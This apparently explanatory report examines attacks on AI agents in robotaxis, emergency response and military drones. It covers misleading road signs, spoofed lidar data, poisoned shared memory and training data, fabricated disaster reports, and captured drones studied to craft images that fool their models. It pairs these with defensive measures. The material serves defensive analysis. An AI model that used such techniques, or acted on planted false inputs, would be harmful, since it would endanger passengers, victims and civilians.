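Waymo's design leaves the fastest decisions to a component that combines camera, lidar and radar data. A language model trained from Google's Gemini handles scenes that need more interpretation, and a separate check then tests the planned path. Waymo compresses its large models into smaller ones for the car. In its description, it does not specify how much the language model's reasoning affects an ordinary trip.

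In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng announced a VLA model that turns images into movement without first describing the scene in words. Skipping that step saves time but leaves investigators no written reasoning to examine after a crash.

An in-car chat assistant that can set a destination has some influence over the route. The car should ask the passenger to confirm any new destination, and the assistant should have no access to the brakes or steering.

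### Messages between cars

There seems to be no public account of cars in service that send each other messages in ordinary language or read each other's memories directly. Some production cars, including Volkswagens since 2019, broadcast digitally signed hazard warnings in a fixed format. Robotaxis share information mainly through the operator's servers, maps and software updates. These give the fleet a common store, so one false report of a road closure could reach every car.

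Two research systems have cars communicate in natural language, tested in simulation. In LangCoop (2025), cars send each other text messages describing what they see and intend to do. The messages are under 2 kilobytes and use 96% less data than sending images. In CoLMDriver (2025), cars negotiate who goes first, and the system completed 11% more of its test scenarios than earlier methods.

Researchers have studied these negotiations much more than attacks on them. The nearest evidence on cars concerns shared sensor data. In a 2024 USENIX Security study, attackers who sent false lidar data to other cars made objects appear or disappear in over 86% of simulated cases. Uncompromised cars detected 91.5% of the attacks by comparing their observations. InfectBot, described earlier, suggests that false claims in language would also spread, although its robots were not driving in traffic.

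When cars negotiate who goes first, comparing observations can't confirm what each car will do next. If one car sends the message "I will let you go first", a second car can measure the first one's position and speed, but not whether it will yield. The second car should enter the junction only when its own sensors show the first car slowing down, which loses some of the time that negotiation was meant to save.

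### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

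Waymo gives no number for the cars that got stuck. GSMinfo, summarising public records that the magazine Fast Company reviewed, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up a fire crew on its way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls.

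Some of the cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers handle each car separately.

### How a queue of helpers fails

Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes 30 seconds, and 50 operators are on duty. The time to clear the queue is

$$T = \frac{1000 \times 30}{50} = 600 \text{ seconds} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

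The average car waits about five minutes, and the last ones wait almost ten.

In a long power cut, cars that have received help soon need it again. The 50 operators can answer 100 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every ten minutes at best. If a car drives for five minutes before reaching another junction where it needs help, it spends the remaining five minutes waiting for help or receiving it, so half the fleet is standing still at any time. Hiring more operators during the emergency is hardly possible.

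Waymo's real numbers are similar. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 remote helpers for the whole company, and Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports more than 800 cars in the Bay Area alone. If each of those cars made one request that took 30 seconds to handle, all 70 helpers would be busy for almost six minutes and unavailable to other cities.

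One answer could serve every car at the same junction. If the 1,000 cars stand at 100 junctions, the queue clears in one minute instead of ten. But a wrong answer would then endanger ten cars instead of one. Helpers do make mistakes, and Blasting News reports that a helper told a car to pass a school bus that had its warning lights on.

An attacker could deliberately fill the queue without breaking into any car, for instance by placing confusing signs at many junctions. The operator should therefore measure how many requests the fleet can make at once and decide in advance when to stop taking passengers.

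### Stops in Wuhan and elsewhere

The largest known stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in traffic. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

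The cause has not been made public, so other operators can't check whether their fleets have the same fault. A customer service agent told one passenger that it was a network fault, according to FintecDaily, but that is not an official finding. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that it resumed issuing them after a safety review that ended in late June. By August, passengers could call Baidu's cars in some outer districts of Wuhan.

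Weather can also stop a fleet. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets. In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After the software update, another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Because the cars run the same software, one such case is a reason to examine the whole fleet.

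### What a road fleet needs

**Fast decisions in the car.** At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so it covers 1.4 metres during the 99-millisecond delay that Nvidia reports for Alpamayo in road tests. The defence by Chang and colleagues makes three calls. At 99 milliseconds per call, the car would travel at least 4 metres before they finished, and far more with a slower model. That may be acceptable for reading a distant sign, but emergency braking, like a factory's light curtain, has to work without waiting for the model. Remote helpers respond even more slowly, so they can advise a stopped car but can't act in time to keep a moving one from crashing.

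The car must be able to leave the traffic lane and stop somewhere safe without a network connection or a human response. Stopping at once may be right when the sensors fail, but in the middle lane of a ring road it creates a new danger. The car should keep enough working sensors and stored map data to reach the roadside, and the operator can test this by cutting the connection during a trial drive.

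**Checks against the map and other sensors.** One useful rule lets text in the scene make the car more careful but never less. A "Road closed" sign can then stop the car, but no sign can make it ignore a red light or an obstacle that the lidar detects. A prankster can still close a street with a fake sign, and the map alone can't show whether a sign is real, because it may be older than the roadworks.

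**Authenticated updates.** The car should install only software with a valid signature from the maker, and refuse old versions with known faults. Messages about current road conditions should be authenticated too. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars notices of regional outages so they cross dark junctions more decisively. A false notice could make cars across the city less cautious at junctions, so a car should act on one only where its own cameras also show that the traffic signal is dark.

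**Staged release.** Suppose an operator sends new software to 40 of its 4,000 cars, and each drives 300 km a day. A fault that appears once in 100,000 km on average has a 95% chance of showing up within about 300,000 km, which takes these cars 25 days. They might not encounter a large power cut in that time. The operator therefore needs to test rare conditions in simulation and on closed tracks before releasing the update to any of its cars.

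### Which rules apply

UN Regulation 155 is the main security rule for road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to run an audited security management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and detect and respond to attacks. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates. Regulation 155 was written before language models entered cars, and it does not prescribe a test using signs designed to mislead the driving software. A manufacturer that uses a language model in that software should still include such signs in its risk assessment.

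In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. They require an audited safety management system, credible tests, on-road monitoring and data storage, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They would therefore exclude a VLA model that steers under human supervision, even if they would cover the same model in a robotaxi.

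The forum passed the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such provision, so a car approved in Europe is not automatically approved in those countries.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Binding in the EU for all new cars since July 2024 |
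| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026, in force from January 2027 according to a UN official quoted by AFP (WAM gave about one month) |
| Chinese standard for vehicle security | Applies to new vehicle types since January 2026 |
| Chinese standard for automated driving | Drafted and awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| US federal rules | No equivalent of Regulation 155, only voluntary security guidance |
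| California | State permits, which regulators can restrict at once |

The status of the Chinese driving standard comes from 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*.

Remote help is a weak point in these rules. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that after the San Francisco power cut, the engineer Missy Cummings called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. California has gone further than most with a state law that, since July 2026, has required companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official emergency message. These messages need strong authentication too, because a forged one could empty a district of robotaxis or send them all down the same few streets.

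## Disaster response

An emergency service that suspects an attack has to keep taking calls, whereas a robotaxi operator can stop taking passengers. Most of those calls come from people the service has never dealt with, and it also works with borrowed teams and failing networks. Several protections that suit a factory or a vehicle fleet therefore need changes in disaster response.

### What emergency managers can buy

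*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the US market by the research organisation RAND. The researchers used data from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 1,179 products that included some AI, from 717 companies. They sorted the products into 45 areas of work, such as evacuation and damage assessment. About a quarter were designed for emergency management, and another quarter had some record of being used for it. Nearly all the rest were general products, such as translation services, that might help.

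| Finding | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Needs a constant internet connection | 78% |
| Tolerates short interruptions | 11% |
| Works fully offline | 10% |
| Handles privacy-sensitive data | 94% |
| Has a known security concern, such as a breach or missing basic controls | 21% |
| Supplier claims to follow a main AI governance standard | under 1% |

The first row matters most in a disaster, when connections often fail. Even an agency with a working local network can lose access to a product if the supplier's servers go down. Only 32% of the companies publicly offer 24-hour technical help.

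The study's main findings do not include the number of products that are agents, but the descriptions suggest that few act on their own. In alerting and evacuation, AI mostly detects hazards, drafts messages and predicts traffic, while people issue the orders or fixed rules trigger them. Some software for emergency operations centres now includes an assistant that summarises reports and answers questions. Jensen and colleagues write that emergency managers could "in principle" use agents that carry out whole tasks, but warn that many offices lack the skills to check the agents' work.

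Only 11% of local and state emergency offices had AI in-house, according to a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory survey cited in the RAND study. In rural, suburban and small jurisdictions, 39% of offices could not get access to AI. Use has probably grown since then.

The product figures are approximate, partly because AI agents collected most of the data. A model from a second company checked the results, and people reviewed a sample of 240 products. The list was meant to cover only US companies, but its examples include a drone from the Chinese maker DJI.

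### What agencies already use

The software in service mostly does one narrow job and passes the result to a person.

| Use | What the software does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Warns of a possible cardiac arrest, or answers non-urgent calls | In service at some centres |
| Damage mapping | Finds damaged buildings in satellite or drone images | In service |
| Drone search | Marks possible people or belongings in images | In service |
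| Operations-centre assistants | Summarise reports and answer questions | On sale, with little public evidence of results |
| Agents that plan a response | Turn requests into tasks and routes | In research |

Copenhagen's emergency service tested software that listens to calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial published in 2021, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cases with its warnings and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the United States, places including Snohomish County, Washington, use a voice agent to answer non-emergency calls and hand urgent ones to a dispatcher. Of the systems already in use, this is the closest to an LLM agent.

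Rescue teams in Turkey used xView2, a damage-mapping project backed by the US Defense Department, after the earthquakes of February 2023. In July 2025, Italy's mountain rescue service found the body of a missing climber after software picked out his red helmet in drone photographs. Image programs like these do not follow written instructions, so prompt injection does not affect them. But if a multimodal model also chose where the drone lands, printed signs like those described earlier could mislead it.

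### A test of whole tasks

*Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle a longer part of disaster response. Its benchmark, DORA, has 515 expert-written tasks about 45 real disasters of ten types. An agent may have to find flooded districts in satellite images, work out which hospitals people can still reach, plan an evacuation and write a report. It can use 108 software tools and data that include photographs, radar images, terrain heights and maps. Experts checked a reference solution for each task, and these solutions average about seven tool calls.

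Even without an attacker, the 13 models tested in May 2026 made errors specific to disaster response. They misjudged what counted as damage, confused types of sensor data, and combined the steps of an analysis badly. For example, a tool built for ordinary photographs can give a meaningless result on a radar image, and the next tool may process that result without flagging an error.

Telling the agents the correct order in which to use the tools improved accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.4%. The agents also had trouble giving each tool the right inputs. Changing the software around the model helped by at most 3.2%.

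The gap between the agents and the reference solutions grew from 7% to 56% on long tasks. Some growth is expected because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a three-step task 86% of the time but a 16-step task only 44% of the time. An agency using such an agent should therefore have a person check intermediate results, such as the flood map, before the agent plans a route from them.

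### ResQConnect, from message to team

*ResQConnect* (Aththanayake, Mallikarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns residents' messages during floods and landslides into tasks for the authorities. For example, a man might write that water is entering his house and his mother cannot walk.

1. The metadata agent adds the location, the type of hazard and the urgency.
2. The retrieval agent searches a library of official procedures for similar cases.
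3. The assessor agent checks whether the material it found is adequate and safe to use.
4. The planner agent writes a list of tasks and the resources they need, such as a boat and a stretcher.
5. The authorities receive the tasks and send a team. A routing program plans how to distribute relief supplies, and recalculates only when new requests justify it.

The four agents communicate through a shared memory, which is a common record of the incident. If the first agent records the wrong village, the other three work from that mistake.

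The design calls for human oversight of high-impact decisions. Approval is safest before step 5, because a boat sent to the wrong village is unavailable to anyone else.

Without a network, a small language model on the resident's phone can still give advice, and it starts to answer in under half a second. But the phone can't send a request for a boat until the connection returns. Each stored request needs a timestamp, because the family may have moved since writing it.

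In tests on flood and landslide scenarios based on real data, ResQConnect's plans scored 82.9 for quality, compared with 61.4 for a simpler system that searched the same kind of material without separate agents. Its routing program made up to 85% fewer calculations than one that recalculated constantly, and its response times were within 7 to 12% of the best possible. No agency used the system in a live emergency, so these are research results.

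The assessor judges the retrieved procedures but not whether the man's message is true, so a fabricated message with a plausible address could lead to a sound plan and the dispatch of a real boat. The routing program offers some protection because it penalizes every change of route. A few false requests should therefore cause less disruption than in a system that reroutes every vehicle each time, although Aththanayake and colleagues designed this feature for stability, not security.

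### Disaster Copilot and a simulated evacuation

*Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger system, Disaster Copilot. A central agent would direct specialist agents for forecasting, damage assessment and supplies, then combine their results for the emergency manager. The system could run on local devices where resources are limited, and it would store what experienced staff know so the agency keeps that knowledge when they leave. The paper presents an architecture, an imagined scenario and a three-stage development plan, but no results.

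The system's filtering and stored knowledge, though useful, would also need protection. The central agent would filter updates to prevent information overload, so a filtering mistake could hide a true report from everyone. The stored knowledge would remain in use after the staff who could recognise a false entry had left.

A simulation in *LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Evacuation Coordination via Episodic Memory and Cognitive Task Analysis* (Sultimov, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how useful such memory is. A language model directed 150 vehicles away from a wildfire in the east of a town. Its memory held earlier runs in which the fire was in the west.

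| Who directs the traffic | Vehicles evacuated |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.2% |
| A fixed rule that sends everyone away from the fire | 71.3% |
| The language model without memory | 74.2% |
| The language model with memory | 82.5% |

With the memory, about 12 more of the 150 vehicles got out in time. Deaths stayed between 7 and 8% because they occurred before coordination could help. With only 20 runs, the small gap between the fixed rule and the model without memory could be due to chance.

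These figures suggest that an operator who suspects poisoned memory could first disable the memory and keep the model, then fall back on the fixed rule and lose little more performance. Having no coordination would be far worse, so the safe state for this service is a simple plan that people already know. But the town was artificial, and a real town would need its own test.

### Why a filter must not discard reports

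A factory operator can restrict orders to authenticated users, but a disaster response service has to accept reports from anyone. A flood victim has no login and may write from a stranger's phone in a language the dispatcher does not speak. An agent should not treat these reports as orders, just as it should not take orders from signs or delivery notes.

Fabricated reports remain a problem. Suppose an emergency service receives 2,000 messages an hour, 20 of them fabricated. Its filter catches 90% of the fabricated messages but wrongly holds 5% of the true ones.

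| | Held | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Of the 117 messages that the filter holds, 99 (85%) are true. True messages outnumber fabricated ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them results in many wrongly held messages. For nine in ten held messages to be fabricated, the filter could wrongly hold only two true messages an hour, an error rate of 0.1%.

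If the service discarded every report the filter held, it would lose 99 true reports an hour to stop 18 false ones. Even if only one in 50 of the true reports concerned someone in mortal danger, about 24 such reports would go unanswered in a 12-hour shift.

A simple calculation shows when a doubtful report deserves a response. Let p be the chance that it is true, L the harm from ignoring a true report, and C the harm from sending a team for nothing. Sending a team is the better choice if

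$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If ignoring a true report is 20 times as harmful as a wasted trip, sending a team is justified when the report has more than a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of being true. The average held message, at 85%, is far above that threshold. When teams are scarce, a wasted trip does more harm because it delays another rescue, but a report still has to be very unlikely to be true before ignoring it makes sense.

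The filter should therefore rank suspect reports for checking and never drop them. If each check takes two minutes, 117 messages need about four people working full time. They can call the sender back, ask what is visible nearby, or compare the report with a river gauge or a drone image. An unanswered call is weak evidence that a report is false, because the sender's battery may be empty. So is a lack of other reports, since an isolated house may have only one person who can send a message.

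As with the robotaxi helpers, an attacker can try to overwhelm the checkers. If 500 fabricated messages arrived each hour and the number of true ones stayed the same, the filter would hold 549, enough work for 18 people. Putting the most urgent reports first helps only partly, because an attacker can also write that a child is drowning. The software can group messages that have the same sender or nearly the same wording, so that one check covers several. But people in a shelter may share one phone, so a person should look at a group before treating it as a single report.

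### False entries on the situation map

Emergency teams share a situation map that shows floods, closed roads and people who need help. When agents read from and write to the same map, one false entry can affect every route.

If the map wrongly shows a bridge as closed, an ambulance loses time on a detour. Showing a collapsed bridge as open can do more harm, because the ambulance may drive to the wrong side of the river, or worse. One unconfirmed report should therefore be enough to mark a bridge as doubtful, while marking it as open should require a recent observation by a known team or sensor.

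An attacker could exploit this rule to cut off a district on the map by reporting every bridge as collapsed. The map should therefore show "reported closed" separately from "confirmed closed". If a patient is dying, a dispatcher can then choose to send a vehicle over a bridge that is only reported closed, with a warning to the driver and a second route ready. Each entry also needs a timestamp and a provenance record, as in any shared memory.

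Teams using paper or downloaded maps without a network connection keep relying on the old version after headquarters has corrected an error. The map should prominently show when it was last updated, and headquarters needs another channel, such as voice radio, for corrections that could save a life.

### Privacy of victims

A single emergency call can contain a name, a location, medical details and information about a crime. Jensen and colleagues found that most products handle several kinds of sensitive data at once, and that some send users' text or documents to an outside language-model provider. Burglars could use a list of evacuated streets to find empty houses, and a violent partner could use a list of shelter residents to find someone.

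An agent should pass on only what the next person needs. A rescue boat crew needs to know that a woman cannot walk, but not her full medical history. A public map can show that a district needs water without marking individual houses. These limits have to apply to the agents' shared memory as well as their messages.

After the flood, the agency can move its records to a restricted archive with a fixed deletion date and remove them from the agents' memory. Deleting everything immediately would also cause harm, because families may still be looking for relatives and investigators may need the messages to find out whether somebody manipulated the response.

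### Agencies that join for a few days

A neighbouring fire service may arrive with its own drones, software and agents. It needs access within minutes, but the host agency may know nothing about how secure the visiting service's systems are. Jensen and colleagues found that few products on the market support coordination between organisations.

Much of the work is therefore best done before the disaster. Agencies that expect to help each other can exchange contact details and the public keys that verify digital signatures. Coordinating volunteers similarly depends on lists of people with checked credentials, according to the RAND study. If an unknown group arrives, the host can give it limited access while calling the group's parent organisation on an independently found number.

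Each visiting team then receives a temporary credential, a signed digital pass that states the team's role, area and permitted actions, and when the pass expires. A drone team might be allowed to add images of one valley to the map, but not to read victims' records or assign ambulances. The pass should also apply to the team's agents, which should not be able to transfer it.

Expiry matters because cancellation needs a working network. A device without a connection can check the signature and the expiry time, but it cannot receive notice that the host has cancelled the pass. If a team loses a tablet two hours into a 12-hour pass, whoever finds it may have access to offline devices for up to ten hours.

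A one-hour pass would limit that risk, but a three-hour network failure would lock out an honest team in the middle of a rescue. Different permissions can expire at different times. Without renewal, access to victims' records might end after an hour, and authority to assign other teams after a shift. The right to report should never expire, although the system can mark a report from an expired pass as unconfirmed. The devices also need accurate clocks, because a slow clock keeps a pass valid for too long.

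When the visiting team leaves, the host should end the team's access even if the pass has time left. The host also has to remove any permanent connection set up in a hurry, such as a shared password or an automatic data feed, because these keep working after the pass expires.

### Attacks on record

There seems to be no public report of an attack on a multimodal LLM agent used in disaster response. So few of these agents are in service that the lack of reports is little evidence of how well they would resist one. Jensen and colleagues list prompt injection among the new security risks of AI products and note that ordinary security controls do not address it.

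Attackers have repeatedly hit the older systems these agents would connect to. In April 2017, somebody used a radio signal to set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas at night, and worried residents flooded the emergency line. In March 2018, ransomware disabled Baltimore's computer-aided dispatch, and staff had to relay calls manually. In November 2025, a ransomware attack shut down CodeRED, an alert service used by many US towns and counties, and the attackers stole subscribers' data. The supplier rebuilt the service from a backup made that March, so people who had signed up since then were missing.

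None of these attacks needed a language model, and an agent connected to the same systems would have failed when they did or repeated their false alarms. In Baltimore, calls still got through because staff could do the work without the software. An agency that gives more of this work to AI agents has to keep its staff practising how to do it by hand, including the newest dispatchers, who may never have done it that way.

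## Military missions

An enemy army can capture a drone, take it apart and study it for months. It can also jam radio links, plant false information and recruit insiders, and it will keep trying if a first attempt fails. The damage depends on what the compromised agent does. An agent that summarises documents may give an officer a false fact, while one that directs armed drones may get people killed. Three kinds of use therefore need separate treatment: staff work and intelligence, planning and command, and control of drones or vehicles.

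### Staff work and intelligence

The United States has published a lot about its programmes, although much of it is the government's account of its own success. The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a 9 January memo that launched seven projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial models. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the department's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the platform had 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed agents.

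Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, gives a higher count of more than 100,000 agents on unclassified networks, with about 25,000 sessions a day. That averages about one session per agent every four days, so many of the agents probably do very little. Unused agents can still have access to files, so the department needs a list of its agents and a way to switch them off.

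In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use AI on classified networks for staff work, including planning operations and choosing targets, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

Maven Smart System is the main US system in service for intelligence. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video and has over 50,000 users. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, this year's campaign against Iran. He says they cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These may be different steps. He gives no error rate for either and does not say how much of the work language models do.

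NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army, says that soldiers in Ukraine have used a Palantir app to type questions and receive information selected by a language model. In 2024, Chinese military researchers described an intelligence analysis tool they had built on Meta's open Llama model, but their paper did not show that any unit used it.

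### Planning and command

Agent Network, another of the seven US projects, connects agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It launched on 25 June, and its first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department wants to offer agents through one common network instead of having each unit build its own tools.

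The official descriptions of Agent Network differ in scope. The January memo covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). But the launch announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". A false entry could still influence a strike by changing which options a commander sees. The announcement also says the system will be tested throughout development and fielding, so it is safer to regard it as still being tested.

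The US Army also wants agents to defend its computer networks. Its cyber command has "mapped out" a whole protection team made up of agents (Lawrence, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). An Army official warned in August that vulnerable agents would give an enemy more to attack (Lawrence, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

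Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China claimed a planning system based on the DeepSeek model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This figure does not measure the quality of the assessments.

### Drones and vehicles

Swarm Forge is the US project for new ways of fighting with AI-enabled machines. In May, Stanley described it as a semi-autonomous swarm programme still in testing. On 30 September, the Pentagon began planning an Autonomous Warfare Command for October 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes the command as still a concept.

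WIRED described a demonstration by the US company Anduril in which an operator gave spoken orders to a group of small jets, for example to intercept a simulated enemy. A language model interpreted the speech and answered in a synthetic voice, while other software flew the jets.

WIRED also described a demonstration by the company Scout AI, in which language models had a larger role than in the first demonstration. A large model interpreted an order to destroy a truck and sent instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones. Lower-level software controlled the movements, but a model on one of the drones gave the command to fly at the truck and detonate. A false message could therefore do much more damage in this system than in the first. Both were company demonstrations at test sites, so they do not show how the systems would perform against an enemy who tries to deceive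 them.

| Use | System | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work | GenAI.mil agents (US) | In service |
| Intelligence | Maven Smart System (US and NATO) | In service |
| Intelligence | Llama-based analysis (China) | In research |
| Planning | Agent Network (US) | On trial |
| Planning | DeepSeek-based scenarios (China) | In research |
| Drones | Swarm Forge (US) | On trial |
| Drones | Anduril and Scout AI demonstrations (US) | On trial |
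| Drones | Swarmer's coordination software (Ukraine) | In combat use, not known to rely on a language model |
| Aircraft | Gripen fighter with Helsing's AI pilot (Sweden and Germany) | On trial, not known to rely on a language model |

The last two rows show that a drone swarm or an AI pilot does not have to include a language model. Jamming and deceptive images may still affect these systems.

### When the adversary is a state

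A captured drone can give the enemy a working copy of its model. Gu and colleagues assumed this level of access in *Agent Smith*. It seemed unlikely for a warehouse with a closed model, but an army that loses drones every day has to expect it. The enemy can then test thousands of signs or image patterns in private and use only those that fool the model. The drone's memory may also reveal where other drones are and what they are looking for. Encryption and chips that erase their keys when opened can delay the enemy's access, but it is safest to keep only what the current mission needs in memory.

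Armies also deceive cameras without computed patterns. Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers covered with car tyres, and an official at US Central Command later said this made it harder for image-matching software to recognise the aircraft. Inflatable tanks, by contrast, are meant to be mistaken for real ones. An infrared camera may show that a decoy has no warm engine, unless the decoy contains a heater.

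A state can also plant false training data long before it needs the effect. Freestone notes that an attacker may only have to edit public web pages that a developer later collects for training. The paper recommends training on vetted data and freezing models once deployed. The US strategy, by contrast, calls for the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Faster updates can remove known weaknesses, but they leave less time to find new ones.

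Insiders have genuine logins and signatures, but requiring a second person to approve any order to enter a new area or use a weapon would stop an insider acting alone. In an emergency, though, the second person may be asleep or out of contact.

### Forty reconnaissance drones

Suppose 40 drones watch a front line and report vehicles, roadblocks and damaged bridges. The enemy has compromised each of them with a probability of 1%, for example by capturing it and sending it back with altered software. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one drone is compromised is

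$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

| Compromised drones | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| One | 27.0% |
| Two | 5.3% |
| Three or more | 0.7% |

A headquarters that acts on single reports is therefore exposed to false ones on about a third of its missions. If it waits until three drones confirm a report, the enemy needs at least three compromised drones, and it has that many on fewer than one mission in 100. These drones must also be able to see the bridge in question. The chance that three specific drones are all compromised is one in a million.

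A shared signing key would undo most of this protection. If all 40 drones use the same key, the enemy can extract it from one drone and sign reports as the others. Its chance of forging three confirmations then rises from 0.7% to 33%. Giving each drone its own key avoids this with little overhead.

It is harder to avoid using the same model on every drone. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the enemy knows a disguise that fools this model. Three given drones can then all report the same false scene about once in 1,000 missions, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. More drones of the same type would not help, because the disguise would fool them too, just as robots with correlated errors can outvote correct ones. A radar image or a human scout's report would be a better third confirmation.

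Confirmation also takes time, and if the second and third drones need ten minutes to arrive, the reported vehicle may have left. One report can be enough to warn soldiers to take cover, because a false alarm does them little harm, but a strike or a river crossing needs more than one report.

### Lost links and lost identities

When the enemy captures a drone, headquarters has to revoke its identity. But a captured drone can look the same as a jammed one, because neither answers. If the software revokes the identity of every drone that misses three check-ins, the enemy can make it expel the whole fleet by jamming the drones for a few minutes.

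A better first step is to mark a silent drone as doubtful. Its reports still arrive when the link returns, but nobody acts on them without confirmation, and it receives no new secrets. A person can restore it after checking its position and recorded flight, or permanently cancel its key. Some of the other drones may be out of contact and miss the cancellation, so every key should also expire at the end of the mission.

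Each drone also needs orders for when it loses its link, covering the area, the task, a time limit and what to do at the end. Flying straight home is a poor choice if the enemy can follow the drone to its base. A drone that relies on satellite navigation may not find its way, because the enemy can jam or fake those signals as well.

A drone must not gain authority when it loses its link to the operator. A reconnaissance drone can keep taking photographs, but it should not start choosing targets. Some militaries want more autonomy for when the link fails. Ukraine uses drones that lock on to a target the operator has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, so jamming near the target no longer protects it. The operator makes the decision before the link fails, but the drone can't detect whether a civilian car arrives beside the target afterwards.

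The same principle applies to messages. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions that the commander's signed order allows, and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ the sets that later messages from other agents would allow. The drone may then take only actions in

$$A = A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k$$

Each message can remove actions from this set but never add any. A false coordination rule, like the one that misled the InfectBot escort team, could make a drone stop but could not send it into a forbidden area. Stopping the drone may be enough for an enemy, so the commander needs a separate authenticated channel to reset the restrictions. Ordinary software has to calculate $A$, as with other permissions.

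### The Army's command system

The best official evidence on access control in a networked command system is a memo about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the US Army is developing to share data between headquarters and units. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in the memo on 5 September 2025, "We cannot control who sees what" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025, relaying a Reuters report). Chiulli also could not verify that the software was secure, and thought an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected.

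The prototype had no role-based access control, according to the Ukrainian site dev.ua. Anyone with access to the platform could reach all its applications and data.

Anduril, one of the developers, called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated the problems (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). An exercise went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo. By August 2026, security teams were continuously scanning new software and reviewing every application before use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

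The Army has since tested NGC2 with two divisions and declared it ready to scale. Executive Gov reports a plan to equip all 11 divisions, two or three a year. There seems to be no public test of whether the access controls now work.

This matters more once agents use such a system. A clerk with too much access can read a few hundred documents in a day, while an agent with the same access can search every document available to it within minutes. Code scans can find faulty software but may miss an overly broad permission. The January strategy also adds pressure to connect data. It lets the chief AI office direct the release of any departmental data, within security guidelines, to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

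### Memory with compartments

Classified information has a level, such as "secret" or "top secret", and often a compartment. A compartment limits access to people approved for one subject, so a high clearance alone is not enough. A shared memory can break this separation even if no document is copied.

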